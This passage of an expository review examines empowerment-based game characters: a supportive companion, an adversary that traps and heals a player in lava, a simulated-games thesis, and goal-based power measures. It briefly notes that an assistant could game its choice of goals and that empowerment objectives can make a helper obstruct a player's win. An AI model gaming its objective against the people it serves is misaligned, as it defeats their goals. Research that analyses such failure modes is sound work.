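A rough calculation shows how much the companion's choice depends on the weights. If it could only move or stay idle, going in would cut its two-step empowerment from 3.70 bits to 2.32, which lowers its score by 0.28 when that empowerment has a weight of 0.2. To offset this, going in would have to raise its transfer empowerment by at least 0.92 bits at a transfer weight of 0.3. At a transfer weight of 0.1, the gain would have to be at least 2.76 bits, so the companion would probably stay behind.

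Guckelsberger and colleagues report that the companion followed the player through the corridor and into the next room at transfer weights of 0.3 and above. They chose 0.3, the lowest of these weights, so there may be little room for error. They expect the companion to cope with other bottlenecks in the same way, but this corridor was the only one they tested.

The third situation tests whether the companion can stay close without blocking the player. On open floor, the player can reach 13 cells in two steps. A companion directly in front of the player blocks two of them, the cell it stands on and the one behind it. A companion diagonally next to the player blocks only its own cell, since characters can't move diagonally and the player can walk around it.

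The player also blocks the companion, so both characters' empowerment is lower when they are next to each other. With only these two terms, the companion would keep its distance. Transfer empowerment draws it back, so it prefers the player's diagonals and either goes ahead or follows. This depends on the balance between the transfer weight and the other two, but Guckelsberger and colleagues don't say how much the weights can change before the companion starts to crowd the player or drift away.

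### A companion that fled from the player

The second fault also appeared in the third situation, where the companion sometimes avoided the player's line of fire because the uniform model gave a fatal shot the same probability as any other move.

The repair, which Guckelsberger and colleagues call trust, removes such shots from the prediction. Let $s$ be the state before the player acts, $s'$ a state that may follow, and $\mathfrak{E}^C$ the companion's empowerment. The companion leaves out a player action $a$ if

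$$p(s' \mid s, a) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \mathfrak{E}^C(s') = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathfrak{E}^C(s) > 0.$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how likely the fatal outcome has to be. The companion still considers an action with only a small risk of killing it, because that action might help the player a great deal. The last condition requires the companion to have been alive before the player's move. Without it, the program could attribute a death caused by an enemy to the player.

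With trust in place, the companion was more willing to stay in the player's line of fire because doing so scored higher. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider trust, unlike the health correction, strictly necessary for support. They argue that a companion can't work with a player it expects to kill it, and that a longer lookahead wouldn't change that expectation.

The rule covers only shots that would kill. If the companion has two health points and a shot would remove one, it still expects to be wounded one time in six. The health correction makes this worse, because losing an otherwise harmless point then reduces the companion's empowerment. This gives the companion a reason to avoid the player, though probably a slight one, since its own empowerment has the lowest weight.

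Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest a more gradual version for future work. The companion would consider a player action more likely the more it raises empowerment, and would take into account good and bad effects on both characters. They also suggest learning from real players which actions they tend to choose. This would improve the predictions and reduce computation, since the companion could skip continuations that rarely happen.

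The same assumption could be useful outside games. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* suggests that a robot with this kind of trust could concentrate on real threats instead of guarding against malicious or careless people. But people are sometimes careless, and a companion that rules out friendly fire won't step aside for a player who shoots without looking.

### When both are in danger

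In the fourth situation, the companion's duties conflict. One enemy threatens to kill the companion while another attacks the player, and the companion can't deal with both at once. Guckelsberger and colleagues ran this situation twice, changing only the player's health.

In the first version, the player can survive a hit. The companion escapes its own attacker and lets the player take the damage, then kills the player's enemy before that enemy can kill the player. The companion and the remaining enemy follow each other around until the companion kills the enemy.

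In the second version, the player has one health point left, and the companion now saves the player and dies. Guckelsberger and colleagues report this for the default weights and for higher weights on the player's empowerment, so the default of 0.5 is again at the edge of the range for which they report success.

A simplified calculation shows how the same weights can lead to both decisions. Suppose both characters can only move or stay idle, and the lookahead is 1. The player has at most two health points, and the companion has one, which is also its maximum. Transfer empowerment is 1 bit while both are alive and zero otherwise. If the player dies, the companion keeps its own options.

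| Player's health at the start | What the companion does | Player's term | Own term | Transfer term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | Escapes, and the player is left with 1 point | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 | **1.26** |
| 2 of 2 | Saves the player and dies | 1.16 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 1 of 2 | Escapes, and the player dies | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 of 2 | Saves the player and dies | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | **0.50** |

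The companion's life is worth more than one of the player's health points if the player can survive, but saving the player scores slightly higher if the player would otherwise die. The companion decides by comparing two sums, without any rule about sacrifice. In this example, a player's weight of 0.46 instead of 0.5 would be enough to reverse the choice.

The health correction also has an unwelcome side effect. It makes the companion protect the player from small wounds, but it can also make the companion less likely to save a player who is badly hurt. A wounded player has less empowerment, so the player's survival adds less to the companion's score. In the example, if the player had one health point out of four, the player's term would be only 0.25, and the companion would save itself and let the player die. Without the correction, the term would be 1.16, and sacrificing itself would be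 the companion's highest-scoring choice by a wide margin. A real game would have other numbers, but the effect follows from the formula.

Letting the player take a hit seems to conflict with the first duty. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* defends the decision by arguing that a player may well prefer losing a health point to losing the companion. This seems right if the companion will be useful again later in the game and has correctly predicted that the player will survive.

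### How much of the help came from the repairs and the weights

Guckelsberger and colleagues designed the situations and judged the results themselves. They didn't compare the companion with another one or ask players whether they enjoyed it. In 2018, Guckelsberger and colleagues planned a later evaluation in which AI agents would play the game, to remove experimenter bias. The first quantitative results came from a later test in 39,240 simulated games.

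The missing comparison matters because the first three situations are not very difficult. A script that shot any enemy within range, and otherwise stayed diagonally behind the player, would probably have done well in all of them. The study shows that a character can behave like this without such a script, but not that CEM makes a better companion than a few well-chosen rules.

CEM's advantage should appear when the game changes in ways that a script doesn't cover. In CORDIS's *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, a European Commission article about the project, Salge says the team could change the rules and add new elements, and the companion would adapt. The 2016 study is weak evidence for this, because the rules stayed the same throughout. Guckelsberger and colleagues did not include health packs, traps or doors that open, and left these to future work.

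Plain CEM was enough to make the companion shoot an enemy that was about to kill the player, provided the lookahead was long enough. Neither correction contributed much to the corridor result, since the health correction changes nothing for healthy characters and the trust correction came later. The companion needed the health correction to protect the player from wounds and the trust correction to stand calmly in the player's line of fire. Both corrections were in place for the double threat, and Guckelsberger and colleagues don't report what the companion would have done without them.

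They anticipated the objection that they had adjusted the method until it worked. They say they extended it step by step so that the final version would work in all the situations, rather than tailoring it to each one. They kept each correction after introducing it and used the same weights throughout.

This is a good answer to the charge that they fitted each situation separately, but a less convincing one to the charge that they fitted the whole set. They found the weights by experiment and don't report testing them afterwards on situations they hadn't used to choose them. With only four situations and three adjustable weights, plus a lookahead and a trust threshold, a good fit isn't very surprising. Two results are also at the edge of the reported range, the corridor for the transfer weight and the sacrifice for the player's weight.

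Guckelsberger and colleagues admit that these weights might not work in another game, and they suggest two remedies. One is to evolve the weights using the results of many playthroughs by a general game-playing program. The other is to replace the weights with a strict ranking, in which the companion maximises the player's empowerment first and only then considers transfer empowerment and its own empowerment. But the companion in the first version of the double threat would then have to die to spare the player a single wound.

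They also suggest ways for studios to limit surprises. A designer could forbid certain actions outright, which would also reduce computation, or freeze the behaviour before release. More modestly, a designer could keep the scripted companion and use empowerment only to choose between moves that the script rates equally. Each option gives up some of the flexibility that was the reason for using CEM.

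It was not yet known whether people would like playing with this companion. A companion that shoots every enemy in sight fulfils the first duty perfectly but may leave the player with nothing to do. Guckelsberger and colleagues planned to study how enjoyable the companion was and how much control players felt they had. They expected that changing the weights would affect both players' sense of control and how they perceived the companion's character.

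## The dungeon adversary of 2018

Two years after the companion, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius gave the player's empowerment a negative weight and put the resulting character in a harsher version of the same dungeon. The adversary blocked, burned and shot the player without a script, and it changed its methods when the researchers gave it new abilities. In one case it repeatedly healed a dying player, which left the player alive but unable to escape.

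### A harsher dungeon

One player and one NPC take turns, and the player wins by reaching a goal tile. Walls block movement, attacks and line of sight. In the basic version, both characters can only stay idle or move in four directions. Guckelsberger and colleagues then added the following elements and abilities, a few at a time.

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Lava | Takes health from a character on every turn spent in it |
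| Recharger | Restores health on every turn spent on it |
| Turret | Fires an arrow that wounds the first character in its path |
| Trigger | Fires a connected turret, which may be far away, while a character stands on it |
| Push | Lets a character shove a neighbour along as it moves |
| Flight | Lets a character cross lava unharmed |
| Melee attack | Wounds an adjacent character that the attacker faces |
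| Ranged attack | Wounds the first character within range in the direction the attacker faces |
| Healing | Restores the health of an adjacent character that the healer faces |

Healing is an odd thing to give an enemy, and the researchers included it to see whether the adversary would use it at all.

The characters have the same senses as in 2016, except that they now perceive each other from up to three cells away instead of two.

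By default, both characters have two health points and the lookahead is 3. The weights are the adversarial ones from the corridor example (0.5 for the adversary, −0.5 for the player and 0.1 for transfer), so gaining one bit of empowerment counts as much for the adversary as taking one bit from the player. The researchers kept the health correction from 2016, which makes a character's actions less reliable as its health falls.

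The researchers controlled the player themselves and watched how the adversary responded. They couldn't try every combination of elements, abilities and weights, so they concentrated on those that produced the biggest differences in behaviour.

### From opportunist to pursuer

The first experiment takes place in an arena with a wall across the middle and a narrow gap at each end. The adversary starts in the upper half and the player in the lower half. Transfer empowerment draws the adversary towards the player, but the adversary's own empowerment is highest in the middle of the upper half and particularly low in the gaps.

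With the default weights and a ranged attack, the adversary stays in its own half. If the player enters that half, the adversary kills them with two shots, one for each health point. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this type an opportunist. The low transfer weight probably explains why it waits, since the 2016 companion followed its player into a corridor only when that weight was at least 0.3.

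The researchers then reduced the weight on the adversary's own empowerment to 0.1 and changed the weight on the player's to −1.0. Taking one bit of empowerment from the player was now worth losing up to ten bits of its own. The adversary chased the player and shot at them, and the researchers call it a daredevil. The caption of their figure gives the weight on the adversary's own empowerment as 0 rather than 0.1, which would mean that its own options didn't count.

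The opportunist and the pursuer have the same abilities and use the same formula, so Guckelsberger and colleagues see the weights as a way to give characters different personalities rather than as a burden on the designer. That seems reasonable for two such different characters, although a designer would still have to find the right weights by trial and error.

Finally, the researchers gave the player a ranged attack too, and the adversary began to dodge and keep its distance. They state their settings only when they differ from the defaults, so this was presumably the cautious version again, not the pursuer.

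### Pushing the player into lava

In the second experiment, the two characters face each other on a platform surrounded by lava. Each has four health points, and the lava takes one point per turn. When the adversary can only move, it walks up to the player and stands in the way, because this reduces the number of cells the player can reach.

Once the adversary could push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every path the player tried to take back to the platform, until the player died. Its forward model predicted what would happen to a player in lava, and those states had a better score, so the adversary did this without a rule for using lava as a weapon.

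A player with four health points survives in the lava for about as many turns as the adversary can look ahead, so without the health correction, the player's death would hardly affect the adversary's calculation at the moment of the push. With the correction, the first lost point already lowers the player's empowerment. The experiment therefore tests coupled empowerment maximisation together with the health correction.

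### Why the adversary heals its victim

The researchers next let the adversary restore one of the player's health points per turn. It still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was close to death, it began to heal them, keeping their health too low to get back to the platform.

The behaviour follows from the score in a few steps:

1. A healthy player on the platform can do many things, which counts heavily against the adversary's score. Pushing the player into the lava removes most of these options.
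2. An adversary without healing must then either let the player climb out, which would restore their options, or keep blocking until they die. Blocking has the higher score.
3. Healing adds another possibility. The lava takes one point per turn and healing gives one back, so a badly hurt player can stay badly hurt indefinitely. Healing a healthier player would be a mistake, since that player might still escape.
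4. Death would now remove very little from the player's empowerment, because a player who can't reach safety has few options left.
5. Death would, however, cost the adversary some of its own empowerment. It perceives where the player is, so a living player whom it can push around or allow to die gives it more distinguishable outcomes. In the same way, a box that an agent could both push and perceive raised empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' grid. Death also ends the adversary's influence on what the player perceives.

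The adversary therefore keeps the player alive when

$$\alpha_N\,\Delta\mathfrak{E}^N + \alpha_T\,\mathfrak{E}^T > |\alpha_P|\,\mathfrak{E}^P.$$

Here $\Delta\mathfrak{E}^N$ is the adversary's own empowerment when the player is alive minus its empowerment when the player is dead. $\mathfrak{E}^T$ is the transfer empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}^P$ is the player's empowerment, both for a player who is alive but trapped. Both fall to zero when the player dies.

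Guckelsberger and colleagues report the behaviour but not the values that produced it. The next table uses invented values to show how changing one weight can reverse the decision.

| Player's situation | Player's empowerment (bits) | Adversary's own (bits) | Transfer (bits) | Score with own weight 0.5 | Score with own weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free on the platform | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | −1.40 |
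| Alive but trapped in the lava | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | **2.10** | 0.30 |
| Dead | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.00 | **0.40** |

When the weight on the adversary's own empowerment is 0.5, the half bit of influence it gains from a living player is enough to make healing worthwhile. At 0.1, that gain hardly counts, and the player's remaining half bit matters more. In this example, the decision changes at 0.3. The same reversal happened in the game, where the adversary let the player die when the researchers reduced this weight.

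In the first experiment, a high weight on the adversary's own empowerment made the adversary more cautious, as a setting for self-preservation might. Beside the lava, a high weight leaves the player trapped, which is arguably worse for them than a quick defeat. This second effect would be hard to predict from the names of the terms.

Guckelsberger and colleagues compare the captor to a super-villain and contrast it with an adversary that uses Monte Carlo tree search and whose only objective is destruction. Such an adversary would presumably have killed the player, though the researchers didn't run one for comparison. The captor is also an exception to the CORDIS article's description, in which the antagonist kills the player if it can and otherwise pushes them or blocks their way. The article warns that antagonistic behaviour would be dangerous in real robots and calls games a safe environment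 for studying it.

### Flying away and fighting over a recharger

The other two changes on the platform concern the adversary's safety. In the first, it can fly and has a ranged attack, while the player must stay on the ground and can hit only an adjacent character. Lava no longer lowers the adversary's empowerment, so it escapes over the lava when the player attacks. When the player turns away, it comes back and shoots from a distance.

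In the second, both characters can push and make melee attacks, and the platform has a recharger in the middle. The adversary fights at close quarters until its health is nearly gone, then takes the recharger to recover, pushing the player off if necessary. Guckelsberger and colleagues mapped the empowerment of an adversary with two of its four health points left, and the recharger is by far the most attractive spot on the map.

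The 2016 study left health packs and traps to future work, and these scenarios cover part of that work. The recharger became valuable when the adversary was hurt, because more health makes more of the adversary's actions work. The adversary therefore needed no "go and heal" rule with a health threshold.

### Firing turrets from another room

In the third experiment, the two characters start in separate areas. The player is in a corridor with three turrets, one on each side and one ahead, and has to get past them to reach the goal. The adversary is in an open area on the other side of a wall, with the three triggers in front of it. Two passages connect the areas, and both characters have a ranged attack.

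The adversary's own empowerment doesn't help it choose a trigger, because it can't perceive the player's wounds. The other two terms are more useful. An arrow changes the player's health, which the player can perceive, so transfer empowerment is highest on and around the trigger of whichever turret is aimed at the player. A wound also lowers the player's empowerment.

Guckelsberger and colleagues report that the adversary stepped on the right triggers and hit the player on the way to the goal. While the player was between two turrets, the adversary waited between the triggers for those turrets, where it could reach either one quickly.

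As the player approached the goal, they came closer to an open passage, and the adversary could then increase its transfer empowerment by moving towards them, though this exposed it to return fire. With both of its health points, the adversary left the triggers and attacked directly, but with only one left, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance. Lower health was enough to change its tactics, although the researchers had designed this level specifically to provoke a switch from remote to direct attack.

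Some players might call the turret attacks unfair, because the adversary can plan around the player's position even when a wall hides them. Its formula starts from the complete state of the game, and its sensors determine only which outcomes count as different. Guckelsberger and colleagues borrow a distinction between adversaries, which try to defeat the player without cheating, and villains, which are meant to provide a challenge that the player can eventually overcome. They use "adversary" for both, but this one doesn't clearly fit either description, since it seems to use information its sensors don't provide and nothing in its formula ensures that the player can beat it.

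### How far the demonstrations go

The study supports its main claim fairly well. One formula handled lava, healing, flight, rechargers and turrets without a new behaviour rule for any of them. The researchers had to program how each element works, but a studio has to do that anyway. The companion study used fixed rules, so this study is much better evidence that the method can make use of changes to a game.

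It is weaker evidence of how reliably it does so. The adversary's behaviour depends on what the player does, and the researchers demonstrating the method chose the player's moves. They also selected the combinations with the most striking differences and do not report how many combinations led the adversary to do something dull or foolish. In his doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), Guckelsberger describes the companion and adversary studies as "qualitative, observational vignette studies".

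The researchers defend this choice by arguing that numbers alone wouldn't have captured how the behaviour developed or how novel it was. They present the study as preparation for a quantitative one, and they put videos of the scenarios online. This is a sensible way to begin, since a win rate would have missed the most interesting result. By that measure, an adversary that keeps its victim alive might look like one that fails to win. But a small quantitative test alongside the study, with players who had never seen the adversary, would have made the evidence much more convincing.

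### An adversary that expects blunders

Guckelsberger and colleagues criticize the player model most. It is the same uniform model that made the companion avoid the player's line of fire.

The problem is clearest with the flying adversary. When it is over the lava, it models the player as being as likely to step in after it as to take any other action. If the player stands at the edge with five actions available, one of which leads into the lava, the adversary assigns a one-in-five chance to stepping in. Hardly any human player would make that mistake, but because it would lower the player's empowerment, the adversary overrates positions that would lure only a random player into the lava.

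The model is also one-sided in that the adversary chooses actions to reduce the player's options but doesn't expect the player to be hostile in return. It can anticipate return fire only because shooting is among the player actions it considers equally likely.

The researchers propose that the adversary model the player as seeking empowerment. It would then expect a player at the edge to stay out of the lava and a wounded player to head for a recharger.

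This would take more computation, at least at first. To rank the player's replies, the adversary would also have to compute the player's empowerment in every state those replies could lead to. When each character has five actions, this nearly doubles the number of states to evaluate. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest saving time by ignoring very unlikely replies.

In the researchers' third experiment, the player walked down a corridor under fire to reach the goal. The proposal would fail here because an empowerment-seeking player would have little reason to do that, at least until the goal came within the lookahead. The researchers accept that explicitly inferring and modelling players' goals should improve the adversary further. Doing so would also bring back some of the game-specific knowledge that CEM was supposed to make unnecessary.

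### Making it easier or harder

An adversary that exploits every weakness may be too hard for some players. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest several ways to adjust it:

- **Abilities.** A designer can balance the characters as in any other game, for example by shortening the range of an attack. The adversary will adapt to whatever it has.
- **Weights.** Different weights can make the adversary aggressive, or so cautious that it fights only when the player confronts it.
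- **Its model of the world.** Adding noise to the forward model can make the adversary overconfident or insecure about what it and other characters can do.
- **Its model of the player.** A bias in this model can make the adversary treat the player as a threat or as a harmless neighbour.

They expect the last of these to be particularly interesting if the adversary also learns about the player during the game. A player who attacked early might then face a warier opponent later.

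They tested only the effects of abilities and weights, not whether either produced a well-judged challenge. The weights would be awkward as a difficulty setting, since making the adversary more aggressive doesn't always make it harder to beat. The pursuer may be easier to shoot than the opportunist because it goes to the player. In the lava, reducing the weight on the adversary's own options turns endless captivity into defeat. Noise has a more predictable effect in principle. If the adversary's model gives its pushes a high chance of failing, it will assign less value to standing next to a player at the edge, and a designer could raise that chance gradually.

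A real game would also need a faster adversary. The researchers calculated every value exhaustively so that small effects would remain visible. They suggest learned approximations of empowerment, sampling only some of the action sequences, and macro-actions, which combine several steps into one action and so extend the lookahead.

### Surprise and believability

Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a more believable adversary, and they expected surprising behaviour to help. They define a believable adversary as one that adapts to changes in its world and that the player can see as pursuing its own goals. The captor arguably meets both conditions. But they didn't ask players whether they found the captor believable, and surprise can also make a character less believable.

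Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray (2025), in *Breaking players' expectations*, tested this with characters from a Ubisoft military shooter. In their first experiment, 102 players watched four silent videos in which a soldier or a civilian either attacked or surrendered. The players rated civilians who attacked and soldiers who surrendered as less intelligent than characters whose behaviour matched their appearance. They also found the mismatched characters less predictable, less coherent and harder to understand.

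In the second experiment, different players completed two missions and then rated the same videos. They again found the mismatched characters less sensible and less predictable, but said that these characters had more personality and drew more attention. Players who had met only mismatched characters in the missions also became more willing to shoot civilians, while those who had met an inconsistent mixture became less certain whom to shoot.

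The comparison with an empowerment-driven adversary is indirect, because the characters in these experiments followed scripts and the surprise came from a mismatch between appearance and behaviour. Still, the experiments suggest that players might find the captor memorable and also think it makes no sense. The first time an enemy heals them, they could easily take it for a bug. If it healed them every time they were trapped in lava, they might come to expect it and perhaps see a purpose in it.

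Players may not enjoy being trapped in the captor's lava, where they can't escape and don't die, so there may be nothing left to do except quit. Guckelsberger and colleagues were confident that participants in a later study would not be bored. They planned to measure both how well players achieved their goals and how they experienced the game. A later master's thesis, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, carried out the test with an AI player, which scored fewer points against an adversarial NPC than against one that acted at random.

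## A test of coupled empowerment in 39,240 simulated games

A master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland was the first quantitative test of CEM. A program played a game thousands of times with NPCs that had different CEM weights. The adversarial weights lowered the program's score, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. This casts doubt on the assumption that a companion helps players by giving them more options.

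### How the test worked

Guckelsberger advised the thesis, *A quantitative study of interactions*, and Perttu Hämäläinen supervised it. Unlike the companion and adversary studies, it used a player controlled by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a common method in general game playing, where one program must play many different games using only their rules and scores. The player therefore had information about what earned points, while the NPC had none about the goal.

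The program played on 120 maps, under varying rules and with three differently weighted CEM characters. The thesis recorded the final score and the course of each game, and compared the results with those of an NPC that acted at random. This NPC was probably one of the three characters, since the thesis's Finnish abstract calls it a CEM character. With all its weights at zero, a CEM character would score every action equally and have to choose at random. The total is also consistent with the random NPC being one of the three, since 39,240 is exactly 109 games for each of three characters on each of 120 maps.

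A random NPC is a sensible baseline because it can do everything the others can but has no motive. However, it doesn't show how the player would have done alone. If the random NPC sometimes hurt the player by accident, a companion could have done better just by being harmless, which would make the lack of support more surprising.

### The adversary worked and the companion did not

The player scored fewer points with the adversarial NPC than with the random one. This is much better evidence that negative weights on the player's empowerment produce an opponent than the 2018 demonstrations were, because here the researchers did not choose the player's moves.

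The thesis's abstract doesn't give the size of the difference, and with so many games even a tiny difference could be statistically significant. If each of the three characters played 13,080 independent games, a difference of about 0.035 standard deviations would reach significance four times out of five. In a game whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is about a third of a point, too little for a player to notice.

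By the same calculation, a companion that reliably helped should have been detectable in a sample of this size, so the missing support is harder to attribute to chance. But help on some maps might have cancelled out harm on others. Games on the same map also resemble each other, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of games.

The thesis also found that the weights affected how often both the player and the NPC chose particular actions. Frequencies alone can't show whether a change was useful. A player might shoot less often because the companion deals with the enemies, or because it keeps standing in the way.

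The thesis concludes from these results that the weights can affect how well the player reaches its goals and how it interacts with the NPC. It also discusses individual games and suggests explanations for the numbers, but its abstract omits the explanations.

All the results come from one game. Varying the maps and rules makes them less dependent on a single level, but no companion could have done well if the game offered few chances to help. A scripted companion that knew how to earn points would have been a useful comparison, because whether it raised the player's score would show if the problem was CEM or the game.

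### When more options are no help

The companion is based on the premise that more options help a player reach any goal. On a slide that Hämäläinen included in a talk, Guckelsberger claims only that progress in games is "often aligned" with more options and influence, which allows for exceptions. The four exceptions below are inferences from the formula, not findings of the thesis, but any of them could have contributed to its result.

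**Progress can reduce a player's options.** In the earlier grid example, a character had 3.70 bits of two-step empowerment on open floor and 2.32 in a corridor. If the goal is at the end of the corridor, the player has to give up 1.38 bits to get there. A supportive companion that could push would have a reason to push the player back into the room, because at a weight of 0.5, restoring those bits would add 0.69 points to the companion's score.

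If the game stops when the player wins, no action has any effect afterwards, so the player's empowerment is zero, just as it is after death. A companion that tries to keep the player's empowerment high may therefore do better by preventing the win.

Suppose the player is on open floor next to the goal tile, and both characters can only move or stay idle. The companion can stand on the goal tile without ending the game, or on a neighbouring cell diagonal to the player. With a lookahead of 2, the player can reach 11 different outcomes in either case, so the player's term is the same. But if the companion is on the diagonal cell, the uniform player model gives the player a one in five chance of winning, which would also end the companion's options. The companion's expected empowerment is 2.89 bits there and 3.54 bits on the goal tile. Transfer empowerment is also higher on the goal tile, so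 the companion stands on it and blocks the player from winning.

The trust correction from 2016 would remove most of this incentive, because it would exclude the winning move from the companion's prediction of the player's actions, just as it excludes a fatal shot. The companion would then stop obstructing the win, but only because it would no longer expect the player to win.

**The useful options may be beyond the companion's lookahead.** Suppose a switch next to the companion opens a door six steps from the player. With a lookahead of 3, the open door adds nothing to the player's empowerment, so the companion has no reason to press the switch for the player's benefit. A longer lookahead would fix this but take more computation.

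**A strong player may need no help.** MCTS already searches for moves that earn points, and if it finds most of them alone, even a good companion can add little. It may also fail to use the help it gets. If its simulations move the NPC at random, for example, it won't plan a route through a door that the companion is about to open. Giving the player fewer simulations per move would make it play worse, and would show whether the companion helps a weaker player.

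The last possibility matters most for applying the result to people. Many people plan less well than a tree search, so they may have more to gain from a companion. They can also learn what the companion tends to do and rely on it. But a companion that hovers at their side might annoy them, and the scores of simulated players can't show that.

### Measuring options and goals separately

The premise is easier to examine with a second measure that does refer to goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* compares empowerment with one called individual power, which Jobst Heitzig and a colleague named Potham had proposed. An assistant that computes it does not need to know which goal the person has, but it does need a list of goals the person might have. For each goal $g$ on the list, it estimates the probability $C(g)$ that the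 person would reach that goal if they tried. Individual power is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C(g)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is at least 1. When it is above 1, one goal that the person can certainly reach counts for more than two goals that each have an even chance of being reached.

Empowerment and individual power can rank the same two rooms differently. Suppose a player needs to leave through one of 16 exits, and the companion doesn't know which. In the first room, the player can reach every exit but do nothing else. There are 16 possible outcomes, so the player has 4 bits of empowerment and 4 bits of individual power. In the second room, all the exits are locked, but the player can arrange some furniture in 64 ways, so the player has 6 bits of empowerment but no chance of reaching any goal. A companion that maximises the player's empowerment would choose the second room.

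*Goal Revelation* proves that this gap has no upper limit. Even when one situation would let the person reach every goal they might have, an assistant can still prefer another that offers broad influence over irrelevant things. In the paper's simulations of random one-step environments, the measures were correlated but picked the same best state only about half the time. These environments were abstract and not games, so the figure doesn't show how often a companion would go wrong. Game designers usually make new abilities useful for winning, which should bring the measures closer together. Still, a correlation between options and goals doesn't guarantee that a companion will choose the helpful action.

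Empowerment also doesn't measure whether actions do what the player expects. Swapping a player's left and right controls doesn't change empowerment, because the two actions still lead to two different places, but a player who doesn't know about the swap will go the wrong way.

### Why hindering may be easier than helping

The central result of *Goal Revelation* suggests an explanation for the thesis's lopsided outcome. In shortened form, it is

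$$B(s) \leq \mathbb{I}(G;\xi \mid s) \leq \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The middle term measures how much the course of play $\xi$ reveals about which goal $G$ the player was pursuing. $B(s)$, which rises with individual power, is a lower bound on this term, and empowerment $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ is an upper bound on both. A player with very little empowerment therefore can't have much power to choose which goal to reach, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that power.

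In the example with 16 exits, an adversary that leaves the player only two possible outcomes cuts them off from at least 14 exits, and it can do this without knowing which exit the player needs. A companion that raises the number of outcomes from 16 to 64 may not make any exit easier to reach.

Applying the inequality to CEM is a simplification, because the inequality uses empowerment over the whole stretch of play and allows the player to react along the way, while CEM measures it only a few steps ahead, over fixed sequences of actions. An adversary that removes all the player's options for two steps may delay them by only two steps. To hold them back for longer, it would have to keep removing their options, as the 2018 adversary did when it blocked every way out of the lava.

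A plan is also easier to break than to improve. Suppose reaching the goal takes five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, so the player succeeds 59 per cent of the time. A companion that makes one step certain raises this to 66 per cent, but an adversary that makes one step impossible reduces it to zero. The adversary's advantage is smaller on a map with several routes to the goal, since the player can go around the obstacle.

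The short lookahead also favours the adversary. Blocking, pushing and shooting take effect within a step or two. Protecting the player from an attack does too, but many other kinds of help, such as fetching a key or clearing the way to the exit, benefit the player only much later. This may be why the 2016 companion looked competent in scenes with an immediate threat, while the thesis found no support over whole games.

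An adversary that isn't given the goal can make mistakes too. If the game stops when the player wins or dies, empowerment is zero in both cases. With the 2018 pursuer's weights of −1.0 for the player and 0.1 for itself, a free player on open floor gives a score of about −3, while a finished game gives 0. The pursuer would gain as much from pushing the player onto the winning tile as from killing them. The lower scores in the thesis suggest that such mistakes were either impossible in its game or too rare to matter.

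One remedy would be to give the companion a list of plausible goals and let it maximise individual power. It would then choose the room with the 16 exits. But somebody would have to write the list for each game, or the program would have to derive it from the rules. *Goal Revelation* doesn't claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself, and mentions that an assistant could game the choice of goals.

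### Follow-up at Aalto and elsewhere

Guckelsberger now leads a larger project at Aalto University on social intrinsic motivation, or intrinsic motivation applied to the interaction of several agents. The project runs from August 2025 to July 2029, according to Aalto's *Social Intrinsic Motivation (SIM)*. Guckelsberger's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a €540,000 grant for it from the Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation.

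Aalto University's *Open positions*, the job advertisement for the project, describes plans to develop new models informed by psychology, evaluate them in large simulations and user studies, and then use them in video games as a step towards other applications. In one possible model, an AI would improve its partner's intrinsic motivation. It could support a player's curiosity as well as their empowerment, which might suit players who would rather explore than win.

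The advertisement credits earlier work, including the companion and adversary studies, with "emergent support of human interaction partners across tasks". This overstates the evidence. The companion study relied on the researchers' own demonstrations, the robot study used a simulated person, and the master's thesis found no support. CEM therefore needs the planned user studies more than any other part of the project. The project's page doesn't list any publications yet.

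Researchers elsewhere have also studied empowerment between agents. Daniel Polani, a collaborator on the Aalto project, co-wrote *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, which extends the measure to groups and gives an efficient way to calculate it. The paper finds that empowerment leads to characteristic forms of group organisation in both a pair of agents joined by a tendon and a simulated flock. Faster calculation could eventually help extend the short lookahead, but neither experiment includes a player with a goal of their own. *Social Motivations* (2025), a two-page workshop abstract, identifies the modelling of social motivations as an important gap in research on intrinsic motivation.

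## Helping human players land a spacecraft

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested an assistant based on empowerment with human players, and believe they were the first to do so. Twenty people tried to land a simulated spacecraft while a program shared the controls. They succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts when the program's training included an estimate of empowerment, and in 17 per cent when it did not. The program was also rewarded for landing, so empowerment supplemented that goal.

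### One lander and two pilots

In the game Lunar Lander, a player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. Each of the six commands combines the main engine being on or off with the side thrusters pushing left, right or not at all. An attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at the game's usual speed. Most people find it very hard because the craft tips over quickly and takes a long time to correct.

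In shared control, a person (the pilot) and a program (the copilot) operate the same machine. Unlike the dungeon companion, the copilot has no body and can help or hinder only by changing the pilot's commands. It receives the craft's position, speed and tilt and whether its legs touch the ground, but not the location of the flags. It also stores the pilot's last 20 commands, which give some indication of where the pilot is heading.

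Du and colleagues took the rule for combining the two from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It works as follows:

1. The pilot gives a command.
2. A neural network estimates, for each of the six commands, how much reward would follow in the rest of the attempt. Call this estimate $Q(a)$.
3. The copilot discards every command that is much worse than the best one, keeping only those for which
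$$Q(a) - Q_{\min} \geq (1-\alpha)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}).$$
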